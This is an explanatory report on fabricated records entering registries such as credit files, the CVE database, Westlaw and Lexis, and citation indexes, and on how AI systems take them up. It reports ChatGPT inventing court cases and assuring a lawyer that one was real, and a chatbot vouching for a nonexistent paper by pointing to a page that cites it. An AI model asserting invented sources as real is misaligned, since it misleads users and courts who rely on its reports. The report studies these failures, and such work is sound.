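# Synthetic records in the registries that AI systems treat as ground truth

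## How records get into registries and how AI systems use them

A registry is a maintained collection of records that people consult to settle whether something exists or is true. Company registers list the firms that a state recognises. Vulnerability databases list known security defects in software. Case-law databases hold court decisions, citation indexes hold scholarly papers and the references between them, and encyclopedias hold short articles on a wide range of subjects. AI systems now use all of these. Developers train language models on copies of them, search tools fetch passages from them, and checking programs compare a model's claims with them. A registry used for checking serves as ground truth, the records against which other claims are judged right or wrong.

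A synthetic record is a registry entry for a person, work, event or defect that does not exist. Human pranksters and language models can both invent such entries, and the results may look much the same. A claim that matches a synthetic record passes a check against the registry, so a system that faithfully consults the registry will get the answer wrong more consistently than one that never checks.

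### What separates an invented record from other bad ones

An honest citation error still refers to a real work. Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, give common examples such as a misspelled author, a missing page number or the wrong year. A reader can usually still find the paper despite these errors. A ghost reference cites a work that does not exist, so there is nothing to find. The two can be hard to tell apart because a researcher can only show that a search failed, and Han and colleagues accept that a search can also fail because the details are incomplete or the publication is obscure.

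An outdated entry was once true but no longer is, for example because a director has resigned or the company has dissolved. The entry for a retracted paper, which a journal has withdrawn after publication, is also outdated if the index still presents the paper as sound.

Some papers exist but are worthless. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) counts even the product of a paper mill (a business that sells manuscripts to authors) as an "existing" reference, since anyone can find the document. An index that lists such a paper is accurate, because a listing only indicates that the paper exists. Tay also distinguishes unfaithful citations, in which a real work fails to support the claim that cites it. Correcting the index would not fix these, because the error is in the citing text.

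These distinctions matter because much of what researchers know about AI systems and bad records comes from retracted papers, which are convenient to study because someone keeps a list of them. The findings apply only partly to invented records, since a retracted paper normally leaves a public notice, while an invented record may vanish without one when the operator deletes it.

### How an entry arises

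Many entries begin when an interested party, such as a company's founder, files the details with the registry's operator, who then publishes them. How reliable the entry is depends on the admission check, which is whatever the operator verifies before publication. Some operators check little more than whether the form is complete, and people who submit false company filings exploit this.

Other entries rest on the operator's own checking, as in Retraction Watch's database of withdrawn papers. Its cofounder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review, in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), that accuracy requires someone to do the work by hand, and that nobody has the resources to make such a database comprehensive. A check can also be narrow. For a time, according to Tay, the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex indexed only works that it could match to a record at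 Crossref, the agency with which publishers register papers. A match shows that a publisher registered the work, but not whether its contents are any good.

Some entries are inferred, meaning that a system creates a record of something solely because another source mentions it. Google Scholar does this when it lists a paper only because other papers cite it, but the clearest example comes from American consumer credit.

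The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how an invented person gets a credit file. A fraudster creates an identity, often by attaching a fictitious name and birth date to a child's real Social Security number, and uses it to apply for a loan. The lender sends an enquiry to a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on people's borrowing, and the bureau replies that it has no history for the applicant. The lender usually rejects the application, but the enquiry has already caused the bureau to open a file, which the fraudster can use as "proof" that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, perhaps a high-risk one, approves an application.

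Nobody in this sequence certified that the applicant was real. The first lender correctly refused the application, and the bureau accurately recorded that a lender had asked about someone of that name. The error occurs when the next lender treats the record of that enquiry as evidence that the person exists. The child whose number was used faces a further problem, because bureaus and lenders generally presume that whoever first establishes credit under a number is its rightful holder. The child may discover the fraud only on turning 18 and applying for a student loan, and then has to prove an identity that the file seems to contradict.

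### Entries that make a fact and entries that repeat one

Some registry entries are constitutive, meaning that registration itself makes them true. If someone registers a company under the name of a well-known bank, the company legally exists because registration created it. It is still not a bank, because permission to take deposits comes from a banking regulator, which keeps a different list. Other entries, such as the director's name and office address on the same page, are reported, meaning that they repeat what the filer said and can be entirely made up.

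A program that checks a register for a company with a given name will get a correct yes if the company is listed, but the user may draw a disastrous conclusion from that answer. A single registry page can contain both completely reliable entries and entries that deserve hardly any trust.

Criminals have exploited this gap. In a case that the US Department of Justice brought in 2013, as recounted by the Federal Reserve, a ring created more than 7,000 synthetic identities and set up 80 sham companies with little or no legitimate business. The companies obtained card terminals and reported to the credit bureaus that the invented people were paying off their accounts, backdating the account openings so that the customers looked long-standing. All of these entries were reported by companies with an interest in what the records showed.

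### Three routes into an AI system

Uptake, meaning an AI system's use of an entry, happens through training, retrieval or lookup. These routes differ most in what happens after the registry finds its mistake and deletes the record.

**Training data.** A crawler copies the registry's public page on a particular day, and an archive stores the copy. A developer selects text from the archive, filters it, removes duplicates and trains a model on the rest. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, may then carry a trace of the entry, but not as a separate record that anyone could find and delete.

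Deleting an entry from the registry does not remove the copies at any of these stages. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web archive many developers use, says it honours removal requests made in good faith but stores its archives in an immutable format that prevents ordinary editing after publication. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an investigation for The Atlantic found no content file in the archive with a modification date later than 2016. Common Crawl rejects the magazine's charge that it misled publishers. On either account, a false registry entry is very hard to remove once it has been archived.

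A recent copy of a source in the training data does not reliably outweigh older copies. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various open models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The month that a model predicts best is its effective cutoff. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they predicted the versions from mid-2019 best because the training set also included older copies from web archives. Over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Models trained on the Pile dataset did match their stated date, because its builders had deliberately included the chosen Wikipedia copy three times.

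These models are old now, and the study followed revised articles rather than deleted ones. But the mechanism applies to any entry that was online for years before being deleted, because the archives hold many copies of the entry but no record of its removal.

Even published corrections may not change a language model's answers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly labelled the paper as not retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. Their explanations often noted only that the supplied text mentioned no retraction, so a different prompt might have produced more correct answers. But the study used famous retractions to give the models the best chance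 of identifying them.

Tay doubts that a ghost reference appears often enough in training data to affect what a model writes, though he has seen no direct test. Models do reproduce some errors, however. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in published papers, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. It probably entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, and Claude 3.5 produced it too. A false entry that a model learns lasts as long as the model is in use, and it can pass into the next model if the developer trains on the same archive again.

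A **retrieval** system fetches text when a user asks a question. An operator first copies documents into an index and splits them into passages. The software then finds the passages that best match the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them.

Tay describes a safeguard that well-built academic tools use. Each passage has an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier. An ordinary program then confirms that the identifier exists and replaces it with the stored citation, so the model can't invent a reference. However, the safeguard relies entirely on the database, so a synthetic record stored there passes the check because its identifier is valid.

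A deleted entry stays available through this route until the index's operator removes its copy, which may take a day or may never happen. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited five.

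Removing the copy may not remove everything made from it. Some systems use a language model to extract people and things from documents and build a graph of their connections, with written summaries that blend several sources. Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, reviewed the source code of 17 such open-source frameworks. Only five let an operator delete a document, and none of those five has documentation or tests to show that the resulting graph matches one built without the document. Deleting a tenth of the documents from a collection of 11,402 passages took LightRAG, a popular framework, 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls, because it had to rewrite the blended descriptions. Allu's own system took 14 seconds. Allu works for a company and is comparing his own product, so the timings deserve some caution, but anyone can repeat the code review. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting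 memory, adds that a removed document can also remain in cached prompts and stored summaries.

**Lookup.** An agent (a model that can operate other software) or a checking tool sends a name, title or number to the registry and reads the reply. In principle, this route stops returning a false entry as soon as the registry deletes it. After a journal retracted a cancer paper on May 12, 2025, MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* confirmed that both the publisher's page and the medical index PubMed showed the retraction. A tool that then queried either one directly would have received the right answer.

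Many tools query a copy instead, and so inherit its delays. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex has flagged, so a retraction has to reach OpenAlex before it can reach Elicit's users. Other tools seem not to check for retractions at all. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. They asked five questions about each article, including directly whether it was retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles, while the three tools marketed for research did so for none. The scoring was strict ("heavily criticized" did not count as "retracted") and newer models have since replaced these, but the results show that having access to a live source did not guarantee that a tool would use it.

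Deletion also makes an empty lookup result ambiguous. The thing may never have existed, the operator may have removed a false record of it, or the registry may never have covered it.

### Circular confirmation

Checking a doubtful source against a second one helps only if the second did not get its information from the first. Circular confirmation occurs when sources appear to support a claim but their information comes, directly or indirectly, from the claim itself.

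On Wikipedia this pattern is called citogenesis, a term the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined in 2011. Someone adds an unsupported statement to an article, and a journalist in a hurry repeats it without saying where it came from. An editor then cites the journalist's piece in the Wikipedia article, which makes the statement look well sourced.

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* traces a hoax that began on February 6, 2012, when a student named Alex edited Wikipedia's article on the toaster. He changed it to say that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting beside him in a lecture, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror repeated the claim. A year later Alex created an article about MacMasters, illustrated it with a doctored photograph of himself, and kept adding to it. When other media repeated his made-up details, he told the BBC, "I would cite them, and they would become fact."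 More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website eventually named MacMasters as the inventor.

None of those references exposed the hoax. In July 2022 a 15-year-old schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited and posted his doubts on a forum. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of hearing about them. Over ten years, accumulating sources had made the entry look increasingly well supported, but the photograph that exposed it was the only piece of evidence that did not depend on someone having read Wikipedia.

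Software can make the same mistake in seconds, treating a citation of a nonexistent paper as evidence that the paper exists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a ghost reference, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to the web page of a journal article that had cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake by finding the social media post that had exposed it.

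### Admission, uptake and effect

Any claim about harm from synthetic records involves three separate questions: whether the registry admitted a false entry, whether an AI system used it, and whether anything went wrong as a result. People regularly treat evidence on one question as though it settled the others.

The MacMasters entry was undoubtedly admitted, and many people used it, but the BBC reports nothing about AI systems. The entry led to a themed day at a primary school, a dessert on a cookery programme and a place for MacMasters on the Bank of England's longlist for the £50 note, from which the Bank removed him after further checks. Thelwall's experiment concerns what models have absorbed about real papers, and involves no invented record or harmed reader. The credit ring got false records admitted and had stolen more than $200 million by the time investigators uncovered it, but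 the Federal Reserve's account of it does not involve AI.

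## Traced cases: false vulnerabilities, court decisions and papers in official databases

In a traced case, investigators have followed a false entry from whoever submitted it to the people and programs that relied on it. One well-documented case can prove that a route into a registry exists and show who could have stopped the entry, but it can't show how common such entries are, because investigators only trace the ones that somebody noticed. The cases below involve a vulnerability database, the two main American legal databases and a server for unreviewed research papers.

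### Invented security flaws in SQLite

In late July 2026 a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published 55 reports of security flaws. Many concerned SQLite, a small database program built into so many phones, browsers and other products that a serious flaw would matter to almost everyone. Others concerned an image library and an audio decoder. The security company JFrog audited the reports, and Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, found that 54 were fabricated. The remaining report described a real bug, but with unverified details.

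Several of the fabricated flaws had already received CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. A CVE number, such as CVE-2026-51302, is a public identifier for one flaw, so that everyone discussing the flaw knows they mean the same one. Organisations called numbering authorities issue the numbers. Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products. MITRE, an American non-profit that helps run the CVE programme, also issues numbers for other people's software, and anyone can apply through its public form.

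The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists every published CVE. Analysts at NIST or the US cybersecurity agency CISA may then add a severity score, a category of weakness and a list of affected products to the entry. Software vendors and makers of security scanners build their own warnings from these entries.

MITRE could have stopped the fakes at the start. *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), a record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, shows that MITRE reserved a CVE number for one of them on June 7 and published the entry on July 27. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, confirmed in the forum thread *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the developers during those seven weeks.

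Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other authorities that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code work on an honour system. They rarely verify reports themselves and trust applicants to have done so, because they often lack the necessary money, software or technical details.

Participants in Hipp's thread disagreed about whether this excuses MITRE. One compared MITRE to a newspaper of record that prints what somebody said without vouching for it. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers as an ordinary numbering authority, so the programme's rules made it responsible for checking the entries' accuracy and contacting the software's maker. Contacting SQLite would have taken far less work than reproducing the flaws. SQLite could gain control of its own entries by becoming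 a numbering authority, but Hipp looked at the procedure and decided he didn't want to take on more process.

### How the score and the warnings spread

Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, first rated the severity of CVE-2026-51302 at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), lists the assessments behind that score. An attacker could supposedly exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. The attack would supposedly also affect components beyond SQLite and severely damage the secrecy, integrity and availability of data.

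The scoring standard assigns a number to each of an analyst's answers about a flaw and combines the numbers with a formula. None of the answers concerns whether the flaw exists, so an analyst can apply the formula correctly to an imaginary flaw and get 10.0. According to Berger, Red Hat lowered its score to 7.6 within a day, still treating the flaw as real.

NCSC-NL's time-stamped log of the entry's spread shows that it picked up the entry at 15:41 UTC on July 27. Twenty minutes later, an account whose name suggests an automatic import opened a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), with the false description copied word for word. A severity score followed the next afternoon. Red Hat's score of 10.0 arrived shortly after midnight, together with 21 entries for affected Red Hat products.

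At almost the same moment Tenable, whose Nessus scanner searches computers for known flaws, released a check for this one. The change log in Tenable's *Linux Distros のパッチ未適用の脆弱性* (2026) dates the first version to 00:29 on July 29, and Tenable rated the finding critical. Later that morning the Dutch centre announced in a public advisory, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), that SQLite's makers had fixed the flaw and released updates. MITRE's entry had mentioned no fix, so the advisory contained a new false detail, perhaps because such notices follow a standard form.

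On the morning of July 28, Vipul Nair opened a ticket about a related entry for the maintainers of Fedora, a community version of Linux. Petr Khartskhaev, who handled the ticket, closed it within five hours and called that report and one other "completely bogus" (Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*). He closed it more than an hour before the first severity score reached the Dutch log, and about 11 hours before Red Hat's 10.0 did. The ticket was in Red Hat's own bug tracker, but it concerned different CVE numbers from the same GitHub account, and nothing carried his finding over to the entries being scored.

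Hipp publicly called the entries fictitious on July 29, but the NVD published another SQLite entry from the batch on July 30, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51294* (2026). The NVD published at least nine of the batch's SQLite entries, although Berger examined only six in detail.

### The checks that exposed the fakes

All six entries Berger examined described a "use-after-free", an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. JFrog compared each report with SQLite's public source code.

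| Entry | Score | Claim in the report | What JFrog found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | A named function in version 3.41 uses released memory | SQLite's developers added the function in 2025, so version 3.41 lacks it |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | That version changed nothing in the relevant file |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The error involves two numbered lines | One line is a comment and the other allocates memory |
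| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | A named function in version 3.41 uses released memory | Version 3.41 lacks the function |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The error is on lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The code calls a function with one argument | The function requires two |

A missing function does not prove fabrication, since an honest researcher might have found a real flaw and named the wrong version. Because the line numbers in the two reports he examined matched SQLite's newest code, Khartskhaev read that code as well. The function returns immediately after each release of memory, so the error cannot occur there.

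JFrog also ran the sample attack from each report on SQLite builds with a tool that detects memory errors. Three ran normally, and three failed because SQLite could not parse the input. Berger adds that the GPTZero detector classified the reports as AI-generated. That is much weaker evidence, since such detectors make mistakes and a person can use AI to write up a genuine flaw. The case for fabrication rests on the source code and does not depend on whether AI wrote the reports.

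These checks needed no special access, and some took only a text search. Berger believes that NVD analysts served as a safety net until February 2024, when NIST largely paused its detailed analysis. NIST (2026) announced on April 15 that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that it could not clear its backlog, despite enriching nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying that the agency's ability to keep up "is just not there".

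NIST now prioritises an entry only if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the federal government uses the software, or the software counts as critical under a presidential order, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). NIST still lists all other entries but schedules no analysis of them unless a user asks. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

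The old system might not have caught these fakes either. NIST describes enrichment as adding details that help people decide what to fix first, and an analyst can add them without confirming that the flaw exists. For three of Berger's six entries, someone listed the affected version as 3.41.0, the version given in the false reports.

It is also unclear whether more than one organisation judged the severity. Berger writes that the NVD flagged the entries as critical and that CISA agreed. But on July 28, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) showed no NIST assessment under the newest version of the scoring standard and credited the weakness category to CISA. The NVD also displays scores from other contributors, so its "critical" label may have come from CISA, in which case the two agencies were reporting the same score.

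### What remained after the rejection

MITRE rejected the entries on July 31, four days after publishing the first of them. It kept the numbers but replaced each description with an instruction not to use the record, so anyone who looks up a number gets a clear warning instead of an ambiguous empty result. MITRE's stated reason, that each entry "was not a security issue", is less clear because it would also describe a real but harmless bug. Coopersmith had the impression that MITRE had rejected the whole batch, which would include the one report that JFrog considered genuine.

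The rejection reached other databases unevenly. The Dutch centre withdrew its advisory on August 3, crossed out the text and added that a language model had very probably hallucinated the flaw. But in the machine-readable version, NCSC-NL (2026) left the product field at "known_affected" and the score at 10.0, so a program reading those fields would still treat the flaw as real and critical.

Red Hat eventually concluded that its products were unaffected and that the flaw was fictitious, but the description in its *CVE-2026-51300* still begins "a flaw was found in SQLite". On July 30 it had also published a security advisory for an SQLite update, which listed four of the fabricated flaws and two others. The copy in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, still listed all four after a revision on September 9 (*RHSA-2026:45779*, 2026). Its references include the SQLite forum post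 that Red Hat cites elsewhere as proof that the flaws are fictitious. Software that only counts references would treat this rebuttal as further support.

Weeks after MITRE withdrew CVE-2026-51302, the scanner company Invicti was also still listing it as critical, without mentioning the withdrawal (Invicti's *Sqlite Use After Free Vulnerability*).

AI systems took up the false entries, although the known examples are minor. The security company OffSeq added one to its database on July 30. Eighteen minutes later, its software had produced an analysis that treated the flaw as real and advised readers to avoid processing untrusted input with the affected versions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-51292* (2026) is labeled "Machine-generated threat intelligence", and the page's counter showed nine views. NCSC-NL's file also contains a probability of about 0.5% that attackers would exploit CVE-2026-51302. This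 figure came from EPSS, a machine-learning model that forecasts attacks on listed flaws without checking that they exist.

Another AI system helped to expose the fakes. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as "fabricated". Hipp doesn't report what material Claude was given, or whether SUSE also tested it on genuine reports, so this result can't establish how reliable the method is.

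Berger's larger worry is that an AI agent told to repair a fabricated flaw might search for the missing function and then change working code. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days* presents this as the main danger. It is plausible because so many companies automate their repairs, but neither account reports an instance. The documented harm is wasted work and misleading security notices.

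### A fake decision inside a real one

Legal databases seem to have a much stronger check on what they admit than the CVE programme does, because they take their decisions from courts. In June 2023 an invented decision passed this check because a real court had published it.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case existed and he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases.

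On June 22, 2023, Judge Kevin Castel penalised the lawyers in an opinion that discussed the fake cases by name. He included the text of one, Varghese, as an appendix, watermarked with a warning not to cite or quote it as legal authority. Westlaw and Lexis nevertheless both carried the full text for a few days, with links from its citations to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The account comes from a librarian who spent the night of the ruling refreshing both databases and emailed contacts at the companies the next morning.

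Within days, both publishers replaced the text of the fake decision with an image and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what the lawyers had submitted but could no longer search the text or follow its links.

The court had established that Varghese was fake and had marked it clearly, and the publishers had obtained an authentic court document. The failure came when the publishers processed the appendix like any other judicial text. The warning lost its effect, and the court's record of a fake decision began to function as a record of a real one.

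Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above decisions that discuss suspected fabrications, and leave the suspect citations in place without links. In its notice, Westlaw says that an AI tool used by a party or lawyer probably generated the citations, and that they are not the court's own. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a shorter notice that the citations "may be invalid", with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned to tell users what was wrong with each citation, such as an invented case, an invented name attached to a real citation, or an invented quotation or holding credited to a real case.

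Lawyers identify a decision by the volume and page where a law report printed it, and language models often give an invented case a volume and page that belong to something else. Both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one printed there, so a reader who clicked the link would have found a genuine decision. Lexis intends its new system to quarantine suspect citations and prevent such links.

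The notices can also be hard for programs to use. UNC Law Library did not learn that Westlaw had changed its wording until an automatic alert based on the old text stopped working. Lexis began introducing its new notice before the notice was searchable.

On June 5, 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with its older notice (673 federal), and Westlaw had 797 with its own (645 federal). These totals count real decisions in which courts discussed suspected fabrications, not fake cases in the databases. They leave out fabrications that nobody caught and those that a court caught but did not mention in a published decision. A separate database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June, about 60% of which involved people representing themselves.

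Removing Varghese seems to have worked. Other courts have cited *Mata v. Avianca* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's, but only one has since cited Varghese. A federal appeals court did so in 2026, while disciplining a lawyer, to illustrate the danger of invented authorities. Neither database links the citation. But Varghese is probably the most notorious fake case in American law, and lawyers and judges are less likely to recognise an obscure one.

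ChatGPT created the fake decision, but no AI system is known to have retrieved it from Westlaw or Lexis during the days its text was live. The lawyers' penalties resulted from the original invention, which happened before either database included the decision.

### Rulings that rested on invented law

A fabricated case does more damage when a judge relies on it. A court order is a constitutive entry, meaning that it creates the legal fact it records, while the citations in it only report other decisions. An order can therefore be genuine and legally effective even if it relies on cases that never existed, and it stays in force until a court changes it.

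A woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce case because, she argued, her husband had not properly notified her of it. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts. The lawyer, the judge and the judge's staff could all have looked up the two cases, but the wife pointed out on appeal that they did not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, returned the case to the trial court and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500.

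Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers reported errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued a decision in a securities case that attributed invented quotations to real cases and misstated how some of them had ended. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that did not appear in the state law at issue. He replaced it with a corrected version. In October the judges told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for the draft decision and a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity for the draft order. Both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

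All three rulings were corrected or set aside, but only after a party to the case found the errors. A losing party has a strong reason to check the judge's citations, which makes court rulings easier to correct than most registry entries. But a party who has no lawyer or can't afford an appeal may never check them.

AI tools produced the errors in the two federal cases, and nothing suggests that the tools found them in a legal database. The rulings are therefore evidence that false material can enter court records, but not that AI systems then draw on it. Some courts have responded by tightening their checks on what enters the record. UNC Law Library notes that in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Software can automate part of this check.

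### Fake papers with real beneficiaries

Scholarly indexes usually have no equivalent of the losing party in a court case, who has a reason to check each reference. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a network of fake articles only because she was checking Google Scholar to see who had recently cited her, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*.

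One of the citing papers was a reworded copy of a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, that she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy was on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, but three were listed with the same university affiliations as the real authors. Liebel thought the copy read as though someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the paper and change nothing else.

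The reference list gave a clue to the purpose, because it cited many works unrelated to the text and one researcher benefited most. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, which reprints the Retraction Watch article, the copied preprint was about programmers' misconceptions of AI assistants, while that researcher's most conspicuously cited work was a conference paper on designing a catalyst for chemical reactions.

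Liebel examined the 91 citations the conference paper had at the time. Four came from papers published by the two main computing societies, and the rest from preprint servers. He found 15 fake papers on SSRN that cited it, and quickly traced the originals they had copied by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would probably leave unchanged when rewording a text. Most first authors had given an Outlook address or a fake institutional one.

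Liebel opened every paper on the preprint server arXiv that supposedly cited the conference paper and found no reference to it in any of them. Besides the citations from fake papers, the count therefore included some with no visible source. Retraction Watch does not explain how these arose.

The apparent motive was to inflate citation counts, which can help researchers win jobs and funding. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers, and the reference lists show only whose citation counts rose. The researcher who gained the most citations denies any involvement, suspects that someone impersonated him, and says he reported the papers to the servers himself. A second researcher, whom the first fake article cited often, also denied involvement and asked SSRN to remove the article. Liebel and Baltes accept that someone could use the same method to discredit a colleague.

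SSRN could have checked whether the authors existed, for example by requiring an address at the university they named. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that SSRN has its own systems for detecting plagiarism. Reworded text is much harder to match than copied text, and even a perfect plagiarism check would miss an original paper by invented authors. Google Scholar could have withheld citations from papers whose authors it could not identify, though this would also have excluded many real researchers with little or no online presence.

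SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 papers for "confirmed plagiarism" by the time Retraction Watch enquired, and it removed the other four afterwards. The reason it gave is accurate but leaves out the invented authors. Someone who saw only that explanation might assume that six real people had stolen a paper.

Retraction Watch reports no correction to the citation counts by Google Scholar, and the conference paper's count had risen from 91 to more than 100 by the time the article appeared. The researcher closed his Google Scholar profile, which hides his personal total but doesn't remove any citations from the papers. His profile on ResearchGate, an academic networking site, showed 58 citations, but ResearchGate covers a different set of publications, so the lower number doesn't mean anyone subtracted the fake ones.

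Nobody has reported an AI assistant citing the fake articles or recommending the conference paper because of its inflated citation count. The system documented as accepting the fake articles was Google Scholar's indexing software, which counted references from authors who did not exist.

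## Counting fabricated references in the scientific literature and its indexes

Traced cases show how a false entry spreads, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tried to measure how common fabricated references are across millions of papers. Two audits from May 2026 found a steep rise beginning in mid-2024, but their estimates of the share of fabricated references in the same archive of medical papers differ by a factor of about sixty.

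A ghost reference in a paper's bibliography becomes a synthetic record only when a citation index processes the bibliography and creates an entry for the nonexistent paper, because a bibliography is not itself a registry. The audits mainly count ghost references in papers, and researchers know much less about how many have index entries.

### Estimating the excess

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Library of Medicine.

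Zhao and colleagues checked only whether a paper with the stated title existed. According to their supplement, they first excluded the 18.2% of references that gave no title. Software looked up the others in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research, and found 95.1% of them, allowing for small differences such as three wrong characters. A language model then removed references to news stories and other non-academic sources, and repaired titles that the software had misread. After a second lookup, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the team searched for those in Google Scholar.

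A reference that fails all these searches may still cite a real paper, perhaps from an obscure journal or with a title the citing author translated. Papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also contained unmatched references, at a fairly steady rate. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as background error and attribute only the excess to language models. For each month, a regression estimates how much more likely a reference is to be unmatched than in November 2022, allowing for differences in which journals people cite. Multiplying this excess by the month's total number of references gives an estimate of how many were hallucinated, but doesn't identify which ones. For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 1.3% were unmatched in a later month with a million references, the estimate for the later month would be 3,000.

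| Archive | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The study's best-known figure, 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, covers all four archives. The data stop in August, so the team extended an exponential curve to estimate the rest of the year. PubMed Central supplies nearly two-thirds of the August total, so the figure depends heavily on the archive where the two audits' results differ.

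Several patterns in the data suggest that language models are the main cause, though they don't show who or what invented any particular reference. Fabricated references are more common in fields, and in individual papers, whose abstracts look more AI-written (the correlation across arXiv's subfields is 0.44). The increase comes mostly from papers with a few fabricated references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Real researchers named in fabricated references tend to be already prominent, with 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

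### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not systematically check bibliographies, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. They also accept far more papers than they reject. As a result, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still reached the site.

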